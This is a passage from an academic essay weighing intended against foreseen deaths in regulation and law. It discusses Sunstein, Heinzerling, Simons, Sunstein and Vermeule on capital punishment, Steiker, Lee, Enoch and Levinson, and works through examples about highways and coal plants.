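In *Balancing Acts*, Lyons (2006) explains why intention might matter in this way. People who choose a harm, as an end or a means, become the sort of people who want it to happen. Those who merely foresee it are less closely identified with it, though they must still show that they acted reasonably. This is a good reason to judge the two owners differently, but Thomson could accept all of it because it concerns character and responsibility.

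The distinction between intending deaths and foreseeing them is limited even as a guide to character. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett doubted that we learn more about people from what they adopt as a means than from what they will tolerate as a side effect. An official who let ten people die to save $500 would not intend their deaths, but he would be frighteningly callous.

The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff objects that the usual pairs of examples differ in more than intention. When everything else is the same, he sees no difference in permissibility. The two power plants are the kind of pair he asks for, and people will probably disagree about them. Moschella defends double effect against both Steinhoff and Scanlon. Philippa Foot, who invented the trolley problem, changed her mind. In 1967 she thought the distinction between intended and foreseen harm was irrelevant to moral judgment, but by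 1985 she thought she had been mistaken.

There is also a practical reason to care what the second owner intends. He has a motive to disable the filters, to run the plant hardest when the wind blows towards his neighbours, and to find another way of killing them if they move. The first owner would be relieved if they moved. A regulator who discovered the second owner's plan would therefore be right to refuse him a licence. But in this argument, his intention matters as evidence of what he will do. If government engineers controlled the plant and he could not affect its emissions, the argument would be much weaker.

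### Whether Sunstein needs the limit

Sunstein could adopt this last view of intention, which resembles his view of acts and omissions. He thinks harmful acts are generally, but not always, worse than harmful omissions, because a murderer is typically more malicious than a bystander and more certain to cause a death. He could add that people who aim at deaths are usually malicious and will keep trying if the first attempt fails. The words "unintended byproduct" would then express another useful rule of thumb, though one that gives the wrong answer in the footbridge case.

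On this view, Sunstein could no longer reject the organ scheme simply because it involves killing people on purpose. He would have to point to its consequences, which would be terrible if the secret got out, since patients would stay away from hospitals. He could also say that no one should trust a ministry with such a power. Sunstein thinks that a society probably does much better if most people refuse to kill the innocent, even to save others. But many people would feel that the scheme was wrong even if it ran exactly as planned, and that its effect on hospital attendance was not the main objection.

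He could also keep the limit without taking a position on whether intention matters in itself. His words "at least" leave open whether intended deaths are always worse. On this reading, he does not contradict himself about the footbridge. The limit also suits his hope of persuading people with different moral theories, because someone who believes in double effect can accept his highway example while rejecting everything he says about trolleys.

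Sunstein's argument against an exceptionless rule does not depend on the limit to unintended deaths, because highways would still be a counterexample if intention were irrelevant. The limit would matter more if he used it to excuse a particular road or power plant. Lisa Heinzerling, a legal scholar, objects that knowingly causing deaths is a grave matter even when nobody intends them, and the philosopher David Enoch doubts that the distinction between intended and foreseen deaths has much force when the agent is a state. An official who could answer both objections would still have to show that the electricity was worth ten lives.

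## Heinzerling's objection that this is knowing killing

Heinzerling thinks a company or an official can be seriously to blame for deaths that nobody wanted. In *Knowing Killing and Environmental Law*, Heinzerling (2006) defends a moral commitment against knowing killing, which means causing deaths with knowledge that they will occur, even without aiming at them. This is almost exactly the rule that Sunstein calls a heuristic. She admits that her earlier attacks on cost-benefit analysis left the values she was defending rather vague, and she wanted to name one precisely. She calls her goal modest, asking only that the commitment play a role in environmental decisions, from which she thinks economists have largely removed ethics.

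Heinzerling finds the commitment against knowing killing in American law. In *Climate Change, Human Health, and the Post-Cautionary Principle* (2007), she notes that all fifty states make knowing killing a crime, that modern federal regulatory laws condemn it, and that juries do too when they award damages. The commitment is uncontroversial in ordinary criminal cases. She thinks it also applies to a company that emits pollution knowing that it will kill people, because the company causes those deaths knowingly.

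Heinzerling's example in 2007 is climate change. A heat wave in the summer of 2003 killed 14,802 people in France and at least 20,000 across western Europe. A study in *Nature* concluded that human emissions had probably more than doubled the risk of such a summer. Heinzerling argues that people could once have treated deaths from warming as a possibility to guard against, but that since the late 1980s they have known that their emissions will kill.

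Heinzerling says that everyone who drives a car or switches on a light is implicated in knowing killing. But she concludes that people should drive less and use less electricity, not that they are all murderers. So the commitment against knowing killing, as she applies it, does not forbid every contribution to a foreseeable death.

The jury awards Heinzerling cites are weak evidence against Sunstein, because he and Viscusi regard such verdicts as mistakes. The homicide statutes are better evidence, because few people think they rest on a mistake. But the states that passed them also build highways, and their prosecutors do not charge the engineers with homicide for foreseeable traffic deaths.

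Sunstein could accept Heinzerling's modest claim, because a commitment can play a role in a decision and still be outweighed. They disagree more sharply about cost-benefit analysis, which she considers incompatible with the commitment.

### Statistical people

Heinzerling (2000), in *The Rights of Statistical People*, had already argued that calling deaths "statistical" does not excuse causing them. On this view, a power company could not use the label to defend the deaths its soot causes. At the time, the Environmental Protection Agency valued a statistical life at $5.8 million and the Department of Transportation used $2.5 million. Economists insisted that such figures did not apply to identified people. Heinzerling thought the word "statistical" had made people comfortable with pricing lives in a way they would reject for their own sisters and daughters.

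Heinzerling doubts that it matters whether anyone can name the victims. When someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in 1982, nobody knew who would swallow them, yet the public was terrified and the response was swift. City-dwellers, however, regularly walk past homeless people who are standing in front of them asking for help. She suspects that people help those they identify with, whether or not they know who they are. Two examples are weak evidence for a theory of sympathy, but she doesn't need that theory to argue that people's right not to be poisoned should hold even when the poisoner doesn't know who they are.

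Deaths from pollution may also seem less real because the forecasts are uncertain. Critics of risk assessment have mocked agencies for assuming that children eat dirt in a swamp. Heinzerling answers that if nobody will die, the benefit of preventing the deaths is zero, not $5 million each. If the forecast is merely too high, the agency should correct it. Suppose the agency predicts ten deaths and the true number is probably five. Counting ten deaths at half value gives the same total as counting five at full value, but it makes a scientific judgment look like a judgment about what people are worth. She adds that forecasts can be too low, because many rely on studies of fairly healthy white male workers.

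Economists also argue that they are pricing small risks, not lives. Heinzerling replies that exposure to a risk and death are separate injuries, so a figure that covers only the risk leaves out the larger loss. She also thinks analysts do not believe their own explanation. To value mammography, the Food and Drug Administration started with $5 million, a figure based mostly on studies of male manual workers aged about thirty. It spread this over their remaining 44.2 years at 7 per cent interest and obtained $368,000 for each year of life. The agency was treating the price of a workplace risk as the price of a life, which it could divide into years and apply to women with breast cancer.

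The mammography example is damaging, but the charge that the figure leaves out death is not quite right. People pay to avoid a risk of death mainly because they might die, so the figure already reflects how much they mind dying. Adding a separate amount for the death would count much of that loss twice. A fairer objection is that the figure omits the loss to other people, such as the victim's children.

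The economist Trudy Ann Cameron defends the concept but would drop its name. In *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life*, she proposes asking how much of other goods people would give up for a "microrisk" reduction in their chance of sudden death. Her wording is clearer, but it would not satisfy Heinzerling, who wants officials to remember that some of the people exposed to the microrisks will die.

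Sunstein agrees with Heinzerling about that, since he thinks there is no difference between his Companies A and B. But he concludes that people should be less harsh on the company that knows ten people will die, while she would be harsher on the company that speaks only of risk.

### Weighing before killing

Morawski (2009), in a hostile opinion column titled *Lisa Heinzerling*, quotes her as calling cost-benefit analysis "a pre-killing weighing of the choice to kill", which she thought makes the killing legally and morally worse. He wrote the column while she was working at the Environmental Protection Agency, which he wrongly said she ran. Heinzerling imagined a reality television show that executes a contestant every week. Nobody would allow the show, however profitable it was, and she thought companies should not be able to justify deaths by their profits either.

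Many American states do treat premeditated killing as the worst kind of murder, but premeditation aggravates only a killing that is already unjustified. If a patient dies in an operation, the surgeon is not guiltier for having spent a week considering whether it was too dangerous, and she would be guiltier if she had not thought about it. A company may likewise need to count the expected deaths to find out whether it should go ahead, and the analysis prevents a killing if it leads the company to install a filter.

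Heinzerling has a stronger objection to what the company weighs. In her 2000 article, she points out that nobody may shoot a man just because his death is worth $10 million to the killer and analysts value a life at less. She asks why the same exchange should be acceptable when emissions from a chimney cause the death.

Morawski answers that the television show sets out to kill, while companies normally do not. This is true, but the example can be changed so that the show doesn't aim to kill either. Suppose it consists of car stunts in a city street, and flying debris kills a passer-by about once a week. The producers regret the deaths, which add nothing to the programme. It would still be monstrous to go on filming. Yet at $10 million per death, the 52 deaths a year would count as a $520 million loss. If a hundred million viewers would each pay $6 a year to watch, the show would be worth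 $600 million a year, and an analyst who counted nothing else would approve it.

This version of Heinzerling's example is hard for a defender of cost-benefit analysis to accept. It is less of a problem for Sunstein's argument about highways, because he requires the activity to be generally desirable and could deny that the stunts are desirable enough. The passers-by also gain nothing from the show, while most people at risk on a highway are using it. A coal plant may be more like the show, since environmental risks tend to fall on people who do not benefit from the activity that creates them, as Waisman (2026) observes in *At Risk with No Benefit*.

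Morawski also complains that Heinzerling's reasoning would make him a murderer for driving, since any journey might kill a child. It would not, because an ordinary driver's risk of killing someone is so small that he has no reason to think he will. The owner of a large fleet of vans and the highway agency do have reason to think they will.

### Knowledge in criminal law

American lawyers often discuss guilty states of mind in the terms of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures. It has four levels of culpability:

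| Level | State of mind about the death | Usual offence under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious object is to cause it | Murder |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that the conduct will cause it | Murder |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | Manslaughter, or murder if the conduct shows extreme indifference to human life |
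| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | Negligent homicide |

The knowing killing Heinzerling describes belongs in the second row, where the Code treats it as murder even though the killer does not want anyone to die. But the Code does not grade murder by premeditation, so it does not support her claim that weighing the deaths beforehand makes the killing worse.

The definition of recklessness includes a test of justification, but the definition of knowledge does not. A doctor who runs a serious risk for a good reason is not reckless, because the risk is justifiable. Someone who is practically certain that a death will follow meets the definition of knowledge whatever her reasons, and needs a separate defence. So if the highway agency's forecast of sixty deaths counts as a risk, a prosecutor has to show that the risk was unjustifiable, but if it counts as knowledge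 of a killing, the agency needs an excuse.

One possible defence is necessity, which the Code calls choice of evils. It permits an otherwise criminal act if the person believes it necessary to avoid a greater harm and the legislature has not ruled the defence out. The Code's official commentary describes a man who breaches a dike and floods a farm, killing its inhabitants, because this is the only way to save a town. He kills knowingly, but he can argue that he saved more lives than he took.

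Older law was stricter. Lyons (2013) contrasts the Code with *Dudley and Stephens*, an 1884 English case about two shipwrecked sailors who killed a cabin boy for food. Lord Coleridge, the judge, said it may be a person's highest duty to sacrifice his own life.

The dike example helps Sunstein because it shows that even a criminal code allows exceptions to the rule against knowing killing. But the man at the dike sacrificed some lives to save more. A jury would surely convict him if he had flooded the farm to shorten the town's journey to work, and much of the benefit of a new highway is shorter journeys.

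Adav Noti's argument in *The Uplifted Knife* would help an official even less. Noti thinks the best reason for the defence is that the state should not punish people for what they do in an emergency if the threat of punishment could not have influenced them. Officials who spend two years choosing a route have plenty of time to take that threat into account.

If approving a road is knowing killing, necessity probably will not excuse it. The highway agency's better defences are that the legislature authorised it to build roads, or that a forecast of deaths is not the kind of knowledge that makes someone a murderer.

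### Charging officials and companies

In *Environmens Rea* (a pun on *mens rea*, the legal term for a guilty mind), legal scholar Anthony Moffa (2018) uses Heinzerling's essay to ask whether officials could be criminally culpable for environmental policy. He starts from the premise that law and morality universally condemn knowingly killing other people. Like Heinzerling, he thinks it makes no difference that nobody knows who the dead will be, because what matters is the state of mind of the person who acts. He includes harm from government inaction as well as action, and thinks policymakers should consider their potential culpability when they make decisions and when they explain them to the public.

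Moffa's approach would change what an official can say about forecast deaths. Suppose her staff tell her that a proposed air-quality limit will leave two hundred people to die each year. She might normally call those deaths the residual risk. On Moffa's view, she should ask whether she could defend them if someone accused her of killing, and the question might well lead her to look harder for a cheaper filter.

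But it might also lead her to avoid asking for the forecast, because an official who has no estimate of the deaths is harder to convict of causing them knowingly. Punitive damages may already have led companies to avoid such estimates, and criminal charges would give them a stronger reason to do so. Many officials would also have a simple defence, because the Code protects public servants who do what the law authorises. An official who knows that a town's water is poisonous and tells people to drink it has no such protection. A homicide charge seems far more appropriate for that official than for a highway engineer who publishes the expected number of crashes.

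In *Climate Homicide*, Arkush and Braman (2024) make a similar case against companies. They conclude that prosecutors across the United States could charge fossil fuel companies with every type of homicide short of first-degree murder, which they do not evaluate. According to a summary by the advocacy group Public Citizen, the companies understood that their products could have catastrophic effects and then ran disinformation campaigns to delay a response. These campaigns are important to the accusation because deceiving people about a danger takes away their chance to protect themselves, which would be wrong even if selling oil to a fully informed public were acceptable.

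### One journey and many

Kenneth Simons, a specialist in criminal and tort law, rejects the idea that a forecast of deaths amounts to knowing killing. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), he distinguishes between knowing that a large activity will kill someone and knowing that a particular act will probably kill a particular person. People can acquire the first kind of knowledge just by enlarging or repeating an activity, and Simons thinks this does not ordinarily make them more culpable.

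Suppose two drivers are on their way to hospital. One is carrying five passengers who will die without treatment, but will probably kill someone by driving on. The other is carrying one such passenger and has a 20 per cent chance of killing someone.

If the likely killing is treated as certain, the drivers have the same ratio of deaths to lives saved:

1 death ÷ 5 lives saved = 0.2 deaths ÷ 1 life saved

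Driving over a person to save five seems much harder to justify than taking a one in five chance of killing someone to save one. The ratio of expected deaths to lives saved is the same in both cases, so it gives no reason to distinguish between them.

Now suppose that the driver with one passenger makes the same kind of journey twenty times. If the risks are independent, he should expect to save twenty people and kill four. The chance that he kills at least one is

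1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 0.988

or nearly 99 per cent. He was not practically certain of killing anyone on any single journey, but he is close to certain about the twenty together. If that made him a knowing killer, twenty justified journeys would add up to murder. It would also be odd to tell him that he may make the journeys as long as he never thinks about the total.

The argument works just as well with risks smaller than 20 per cent. One could reasonably object to imposing that much risk on a bystander even once, since few people would want an ambulance to drive so dangerously. Suppose instead that each emergency journey has a one in 100,000 chance of killing someone, and that one journey in fifty saves a patient. An ambulance service that makes a million journeys should expect ten deaths and 20,000 lives saved. Its director knows that the ambulances will kill people, but hardly anyone would call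 her a murderer.

American tort law makes a similar distinction. A person who is substantially certain that harm will follow usually counts as intending it. But the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, recommends limiting this rule to harm to a particular victim or to someone in a small group within a localised area. A manufacturer that expects a few injuries among millions of customers therefore does not commit an intentional wrong against each of them.

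Simons makes an exception for extremely unjustified conduct. A person who engages in it knowing only that it will kill somebody may be as culpable as one who knows that a particular act will probably kill a particular person. The exception might well apply to the producers of the stunt show, who are risking other people's lives for entertainment, even if each stunt is unlikely to kill.

### Nameless victims and a hundred roads

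Simons's distinction is easy to confuse with the question of whether the victims are anonymous. A shopkeeper might learn that one of the thousand bottles of juice in his store contains a deadly poison and, unable to tell which, sell them all to avoid losing $2,000. He doesn't want anyone to die, doesn't know who will, and exposes each customer to a risk of only one in a thousand. The dead customer's family would still be right to call him a killer.

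Heinzerling and Moffa are therefore right that the victims' anonymity does not excuse anyone. The example also shows that a small risk to each person is not always a good defence. But the shopkeeper had an easy way to prevent the death and almost no reason not to use it. The ambulance director also expects people to die and cannot name them either, but she is blameless because she has an excellent reason to send out the ambulances and no safer way to reach the patients.

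We can test whether scale matters by comparing two builders. Suppose each quiet access road leads to an average of 0.05 deaths over its lifetime. A builder who makes one road has about a 95 per cent chance that no one will die on it. For a builder who makes a hundred equally safe and useful roads, the expected number of deaths is five, and the chance of at least one is 99 per cent.

If practical certainty were all that mattered, the second builder would be a knowing killer and the first would not, even though every road was equally good. As with the supermarket chain's vans, dividing the work among a hundred builders would make them all innocent without saving any lives. This strongly supports Simons. If a road is justified, building another just like it does not make either one a crime.

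The result is different when the risk is unjustified. Suppose a man sells a single kettle without a $10 safety switch, which leaves the buyer with a one in 100,000 risk of death. He has saved $1 million per expected death, which is far too little to justify the risk by the usual standards, but most people would think his fault minor. A manufacturer that sells a million of the same kettles saves $10 million and should expect ten deaths. Even if each of its sales is no worse than the man's, the manufacturer has committed the same fault a million times, and it seems absurd to call the total minor.

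Simons could reply that the manufacturer has done more wrong without having a guiltier state of mind in any one sale. He could also treat its conduct as extreme enough to fall under his exception, though leaving a $10 switch out of a single kettle does not look extreme. Heinzerling would say that the manufacturer decided to let ten people die for $10 million and that this is the decision to judge. Her description seems more natural when a company makes one choice that covers a million products.

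A highway agency also makes large decisions, so it cannot avoid judgment by dividing its programme into separate roads. It has to show that both the whole programme and each road are worth the deaths. The hundredth road may join two towns that are already well connected and save their residents little time. If so, the agency should not build it, and neither should a builder who has never built a road.

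## Whether government may plead that it only permitted the harm

Unlike a highway agency, an agency that licenses a coal plant can try to blame the deaths on the company that burns the coal. An official could say that the company killed the people downwind and the agency merely did not stop it. A legislature that leaves cigarettes on sale has a similar excuse.

Sunstein does not accept the excuse that government only permitted a harm. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), Sunstein and Vermeule argue that government is a special kind of moral agent, and that the distinction between acts and omissions fails when people apply it to government, whatever its value in private life. Their main subject was the death penalty, but they thought the argument also had consequences for environmental regulation and highway safety.

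### Always choosing a policy

Suppose a homeowner sues a factory over its smoke and loses. Sunstein and Vermeule say the court has given the factory a property right to pollute, even if it seems to have left things alone. Similarly, if the law lets employers dismiss workers who refuse sexual advances, it has given employers an entitlement at the workers' expense. Governments decide what people may do to each other, so they cannot avoid having a policy, and leaving an old law in place is also a choice.

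They imagine an absolute monarch who defines homicide, sets the limits of self-defence and fixes the penalties. When her subjects kill each other, she says she would rather not intervene, as any private person might. Her excuse is absurd because she made the rules under which the killings take place.

Sunstein and Vermeule suggest that the distinction between acts and omissions may not make sense for governments. This is hard to believe, since anyone can see the difference between a state that shoots a man and one that fails to catch his murderer. But they only need the distinction to carry little moral weight, and they defend this weaker claim by looking at why the distinction might matter for private people.

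Three arguments support judging people more harshly for doing harm than for failing to prevent it. The first is that people who do harm usually show a worse character. The second is that a general duty to help others would leave people little room for their own lives. The third is that courts would struggle to judge omissions case by case, partly because someone who is not helping a stranger may be busy helping her own child.

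An official whose job is to enforce the Clean Air Act can hardly complain that enforcing it interferes with her freedom. Whether the person who chose a policy was vicious also matters little in judging the policy. The third reason applies to government better than they allow, because an inspector who is not at one power station may be at another. But this shows only that an agency must set priorities, not that the deaths at the neglected station are any less important.

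Even in private life, an omission can be as bad as an act if the person had a duty to help, especially if he created the danger. A government usually has such a duty, and its rules have usually helped shape the danger. For example, a minister could not excuse a famine by saying that the government had only failed to deliver food.

### Eighteen murders for each execution

Sunstein and Vermeule imagine a state choosing between two sets of policies against murder. Both include imprisonment and programmes for released prisoners, but only one includes the death penalty. If the death penalty deters murder, a state that rejects it has chosen a policy under which more people will be murdered. They conclude that the death penalty may then be obligatory. They think many deontologists should agree, because most modern deontologists allow exceptions to a ban on killing when enough lives are at stake.

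Sunstein and Vermeule's case for capital punishment depended on evidence that they described but did not defend. The leading study, which covered 3,054 American counties from 1977 to 1996, found that each execution prevented eighteen murders on average. At that rate, a state that gave up ten executions should expect 180 more murders. Other studies put the number at fourteen, five or three. Sunstein and Vermeule wrote that their case would fail if later work overturned these findings.

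The evidence that executions deter murder was already in doubt. The statistician Richard Berk had found that one of the results became much weaker without Texas, which executes more people than any other state. Sunstein and Vermeule answered that nobody would study how baseball teams win the World Series by leaving out the New York Yankees. That is partly fair, but when a result depends so heavily on one state, something about that state other than its executions may explain it. Joanna Shepherd, whose work they relied on, had found a deterrent effect in only six of the twenty-seven states she examined, and in thirteen of the others executions seemed to increase murder.

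The economists John Donohue and Justin Wolfers attacked the studies in the same issue of the *Stanford Law Review*. According to Reason's *Does It Really Matter If The Death Penalty Deters Murderers?*, Sunstein and Wolfers later argued in the *Washington Post* that the data on deterrence were unclear at best. In 2012 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, concluded that the research could not show whether capital punishment raises the murder rate, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

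Sunstein and Vermeule had also argued that governments should not ignore evidence just because it is open to reasonable doubt, since they often regulate pollutants on uncertain evidence. But if nobody can tell whether executions cause more murders or fewer, caution is no reason to carry them out. The case for capital punishment has lost its factual premise, but the claim about government does not depend on it and has to be judged separately.

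### Deaths on both sides of a licence

The claim that government permits the harm fits power stations better than murder. A state without the death penalty still forbids murder, so Sunstein and Vermeule can say only that a weak deterrent comes "perilously close to licensing private killings". A coal plant has a government licence to emit the smoke that kills people.

Sunstein's argument is stronger in one way if causing deaths and allowing them are morally alike for a government. A justified licence for an activity that will foreseeably kill people is then a counterexample even to the narrow rule against *causing* death.

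But the same argument takes away the official's easiest defence, that the company did the killing. She now has to give a positive reason for permitting the activity. Sunstein and Vermeule make this point about a large highway project, which will predictably kill some of the workers who build it. In their view the project is acceptable, "if it is", because it saves lives on balance or because its benefits are greater than its costs. Legislators who leave cigarettes on sale also need a positive reason, and protecting adults' freedom or avoiding a black market may be one.

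A government also needs a reason to refuse permission. Suppose a region is short of electricity, and power cuts kill twenty-five people a year because homes go cold and medical equipment fails. A coal plant would reduce those deaths to five, but its soot would kill ten people a year, or four if the company fitted a $5 million filter.

| Decision | Deaths from soot | Deaths from power cuts | Total each year |
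|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the licence | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| License the plant without the filter | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| License the plant with the filter | 4 | 5 | 9 |

An official who refuses the licence may feel that she has kept her hands clean, but she has chosen the policy under which most people die. The number of lives that the plant saves on balance is the number of deaths it prevents minus the number it causes:

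without the filter: 20 − 10 = 10

with the filter: 20 − 4 = 16

The company's lawyer will probably mention only the first line. He can truthfully say that the plant would save ten lives a year even without the filter, and that more people will die if the agency delays. But the agency can do more than accept or refuse the company's proposal. If it always chooses among policies, it has to compare a licence without the filter with every other policy it could adopt. Requiring the filter would save six more people a year, and repairing the old power lines might save even more.

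The result also depends on how many deaths the power cuts would cause. If a plant with the filter would prevent only three of these deaths a year, the sum is 3 − 4 = −1, and the licence leads to one additional death a year on balance. The agency would then have to argue that cheaper or more plentiful electricity justified that death.

Counting deaths in this way gives equal weight to deaths from soot and deaths from power cuts. Someone might accept that the agency is responsible for both and still think it worse to authorise a harm than to fail to prevent one. He would probably license the plant with the filter, since it prevents twenty deaths and causes four. If it prevented five and caused four, he might well refuse. So the distinction between acts and omissions could still matter for governments as one consideration among others, though not as a complete excuse.

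If permitting deaths is no better than causing them, that could mean either that both are terrible or that neither is as bad as people think, just as the comparison of Companies A and B did not establish which of the two judgments to change. A health ministry with a limited budget must let some people die whatever it does, because money it spends on stroke care cannot also go to cancer. If every death it could have prevented counts as a killing, the ministry kills people under any possible budget, and calling it a killer doesn't help us judge whether it spent the money well. Heinzerling wants the word "killing" to make officials hesitate, but it can hardly do that if it applies to everything they might do.

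### Executions and regulations

In *No, capital punishment is not morally required*, Carol Steiker, a legal scholar who opposes the death penalty, accepts the general premise that government has a distinctive kind of moral agency. She observes that this premise is likely to please other opponents of the death penalty more than its supporters. But she objects to extending it from civil regulation to criminal justice.

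An execution is a purposeful killing. A state that deters murder badly may know that more people will die, but it does not set out to kill them. Steiker argues that to treat the two alike, Sunstein and Vermeule have to give up both the distinction between acts and omissions and the distinction between purposeful wrongdoing and wrongdoing that is merely reckless or knowing. She finds giving up the second much less convincing than giving up the first.

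They had anticipated the point. They thought that because voters, legislators, administrators and judges all help to make criminal policy, the concept of intention becomes "too attenuated to bear the moral weight often put upon it". This is plausible for a transport budget but less so for a death warrant, which names a person and orders officials to kill him.

Steiker also argues that an execution can be unjust *as a punishment*. It may be out of proportion to the crime, fall unequally on different offenders or fail to respect human dignity. A private murder, though a terrible wrong, is not a punishment the state imposes in everyone's name, so preventing murders does not cancel this kind of injustice. *Is Capital Punishment Immoral Even If It Deters Murder?* similarly grants the deterrence studies but still rejects capital punishment in the United States for reasons of justice.

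If the only question is how many people die, it is hard to see what would limit the argument. *Killing in Good Conscience* argues that its logic would justify state injustices other than executions. Steiker asks why a state should not threaten a murderer's innocent relatives, or execute drunk drivers who kill, if doing so would save enough lives.

Sunstein and Vermeule declined to take a position on drunk drivers, saying that deaths on the road might differ morally from murders. But a pedestrian killed by a drunk driver has lost as much as a murder victim. If his death counts for less, the reason must be how it came about, and they had refused to let their opponents use that sort of reason.

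They also thought that governments should adopt only policies they can defend in public, and a government that framed and executed innocent people would have to keep the policy secret. Such executions would also deter crime poorly, because people have little reason to obey the law if the innocent and the guilty are punished alike. They admitted that they were not sure what to do if killing one innocent person was the only way to save eighteen.

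This gives little support to an official who refuses to license the coal plant. Deaths from its soot and deaths in power cuts are both side effects, and the government is not punishing anyone in either case. On civil regulation, Steiker agrees with the premise Sunstein needs.

### The repealed speed limit

Youngjae Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, thinks that Sunstein and Vermeule attacked the wrong distinction. He agrees that a government cannot help acting. But deontologists usually rely on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which is slightly different from the distinction between acting and not acting. A doctor who switches off a ventilator acts, but may still only be allowing the patient to die of the disease.

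Lee takes his account of the distinction from Philippa Foot, who thought it matters whether people die from a sequence of events we started or from one we allowed to continue. The murderer starts the sequence that kills his victim, and the state starts the one that ends in an execution. On this account, the coal company starts the sequence that ends in deaths from soot. The agency's part is harder to classify, because the company could not lawfully have begun without its licence. By granting the licence, the agency removed a legal barrier, knowing what the company intended to do.

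Lee doubts that an agency is excused just because it only allows the deaths. He adapts a scene from the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a prison camp guard tells Sophie that he will free five children if she shoots a certain prisoner. If she refuses, the children will stay in the camp, where there is a significant chance that they will die. Perhaps she must refuse if the children are strangers, but if they are her own, her duty to protect them may outweigh her duty not to kill. A government also has a duty to protect its people, so it is not enough that it has killed nobody.

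That duty has limits. Lee thinks that a father may not kill a stranger to obtain organs for his five dying children. He likewise thinks that government must protect people from crime but also respect limits on its power, such as the rule that it may not punish people more than they deserve. When these obligations conflict, protection need not take priority. His example is the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A lower standard might keep more killers off the streets, but it does not follow that the state must adopt one.

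In a footnote, Lee applies the argument to roads. Congress repealed all federal speed limits in 1995, and many states then raised their own. A later study attributed 12,545 deaths over the next ten years to the repeal. Lee says that Sunstein and Vermeule seem committed to the view that the federal government killed those people, and that an absurdly low speed limit might be morally obligatory.

They answer the second charge by saying that rejecting the distinction between acts and omissions "only begins the analysis", so the time and trade that people would lose under a very low limit still count. They also confined their claim about executions to cases in which lives are at stake on both sides.

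But this answer conflicts with Sunstein and Vermeule's claim that their argument does not require anyone to choose between consequentialism and deontology. If raising a speed limit counts as killing, a deontologist who believes that nobody may kill people to save other people time has to oppose it, and by the same reasoning to oppose most roads. A consequentialist has no such problem, because he already weighs the deaths against the time saved. Lee is therefore right that the argument is not neutral between the two.

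The deontologist can say that permitting a death is less serious than causing one, even for a government. She can then keep the ban on killing for executions and for the coal company, but she still has to say what a highway agency may do when it builds a road itself. Alternatively, she can allow wide exceptions to the ban, but then she accepts Sunstein's conclusion about it.

### What a state intends

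The licensing agency might say instead that it never wanted anyone to die. David Enoch argues in *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State* (2007) that this is no excuse either, because the distinction between intending harm and foreseeing it has no intrinsic moral significance when a state acts, even if it does for individuals.

One reason for thinking so is that people who defend the distinction often appeal to the agent's character, or to what aiming at somebody's death does to a person, and a state does not have a character in this sense. Suppose that sixty legislators vote to license the coal plant and fifty-nine votes are needed. Fifty-eight of them want the electricity, and two hate the people who live downwind. The licence would have failed without those two, but it would be strange if their hatred made a justified licence wrong, or if replacing them with kinder colleagues made an unjustified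 one right.

The state, unlike a passing stranger, also owes the people downwind an explanation of why it accepted deaths among them. An official has to say what the plant achieves and why the agency did not require a better filter, because the fact that nobody meant them any harm does not explain the decision.

If, as Enoch holds, intention has no weight of its own in judging a state, then Sunstein's limit to unintended deaths adds nothing to the defence of a highway or a licensed power plant. That defence then depends entirely on whether the deaths are few enough and the activity desirable enough. The limit may still matter when the agent is a company.

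Sunstein himself came close to Enoch's view. He and Vermeule ask whether regulators may reject safety rules for cars or drugs, and let many people die, on the ground that the deaths were not strictly intended. They plainly expect the answer to be no. Sunstein could say that a lack of intention is necessary but not sufficient to justify a policy. That would be consistent with his answer about cars and drugs, but not with the further claim that a government's intentions are too obscure to matter much.

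If Enoch is right, Steiker's first objection to capital punishment is mistaken, because it rests on the state's purpose. Her objection about unjust punishment is unaffected. But one could also treat executions as evidence against Enoch, since many people feel that a state does something especially wrong when it decides that a particular person will die.

Executions differ from regulation in many other ways, so a closer test is to replace the two plant owners with two governments. One government licenses a plant for its electricity. The other licenses an identical plant because a minority it wants to destroy lives downwind. Nearly everyone would call the second government murderous.

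Enoch can accept this. As with the hostile owner, the second government's purpose is evidence of what it will do next. Members of the minority also learn from it that the state is their enemy, which seriously harms even those who never fall ill. But the old ministers' hatred would probably not affect whether honest successors kept the plant open. This supports Enoch's view of the policy, though it does not excuse the ministers.

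Requiring governments to defend their policies in public would rule out the health ministry's secret organ scheme without appealing to intention, but it would not rule out an organ lottery that the ministry ran openly, which most people would also reject. Lee's limits on state power seem more promising, but they bring back the kind of deontological constraint that Sunstein hoped not to rely on.

### A state is not a large person

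Daryl Levinson's *Personal Morality and Political Justice* argues that moral standards made for private people are poorly suited to governments. He thinks American constitutional law wrongly treats the state as an ordinary person, only larger. It generally holds the state responsible only for what it actively does and for harms it inflicts intentionally, and it considers one decision at a time.

A licensing agency could use all these limits as excuses, saying that the company caused the deaths, that nobody intended them, and that this one plant added very little to the region's pollution. Levinson thinks this way of judging the state hides large injustices, such as racial and economic inequality, which may result from many policies over a long time. Pollution can build up in the same way. Twenty plants might each look acceptable alone, although no agency would have approved all twenty together.

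Private people need some of these limits because they have lives of their own. A woman who spends Saturday with her children does nothing wrong, even if she could have done more good at a clinic. A state has no family or private ambitions to favour. Levinson quotes the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who called equal concern for all citizens the "special and indispensable virtue of sovereigns". Levinson also draws on Rawls, who assigned the demands of justice to a society's main institutions so that individuals could have more limited obligations.

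Levinson recalls an argument from the 1930s that resembles the one about the factory's smoke. Supporters of President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal said that no market was free of government, because markets depend on laws of property and contract. Roosevelt said that starvation was the result of "social choices". A coal company likewise depends on laws that protect its property and enforce its contracts, apart from its licence.

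All this supports the view that governments cannot excuse themselves by saying they merely stood by, but it does not follow that they are free of every limit on private conduct. A state has police, prisons and an army, and people cannot easily escape its decisions, which is a reason to restrict its power to kill more tightly than a private person's. Sunstein and Vermeule use government's special position to argue that it has one less excuse for inaction, while Steiker and Lee use it to defend limits on punishment. Both arguments could be right, because a government might have a stronger duty than any individual to prevent deaths and also be under stricter rules about how it may do so.

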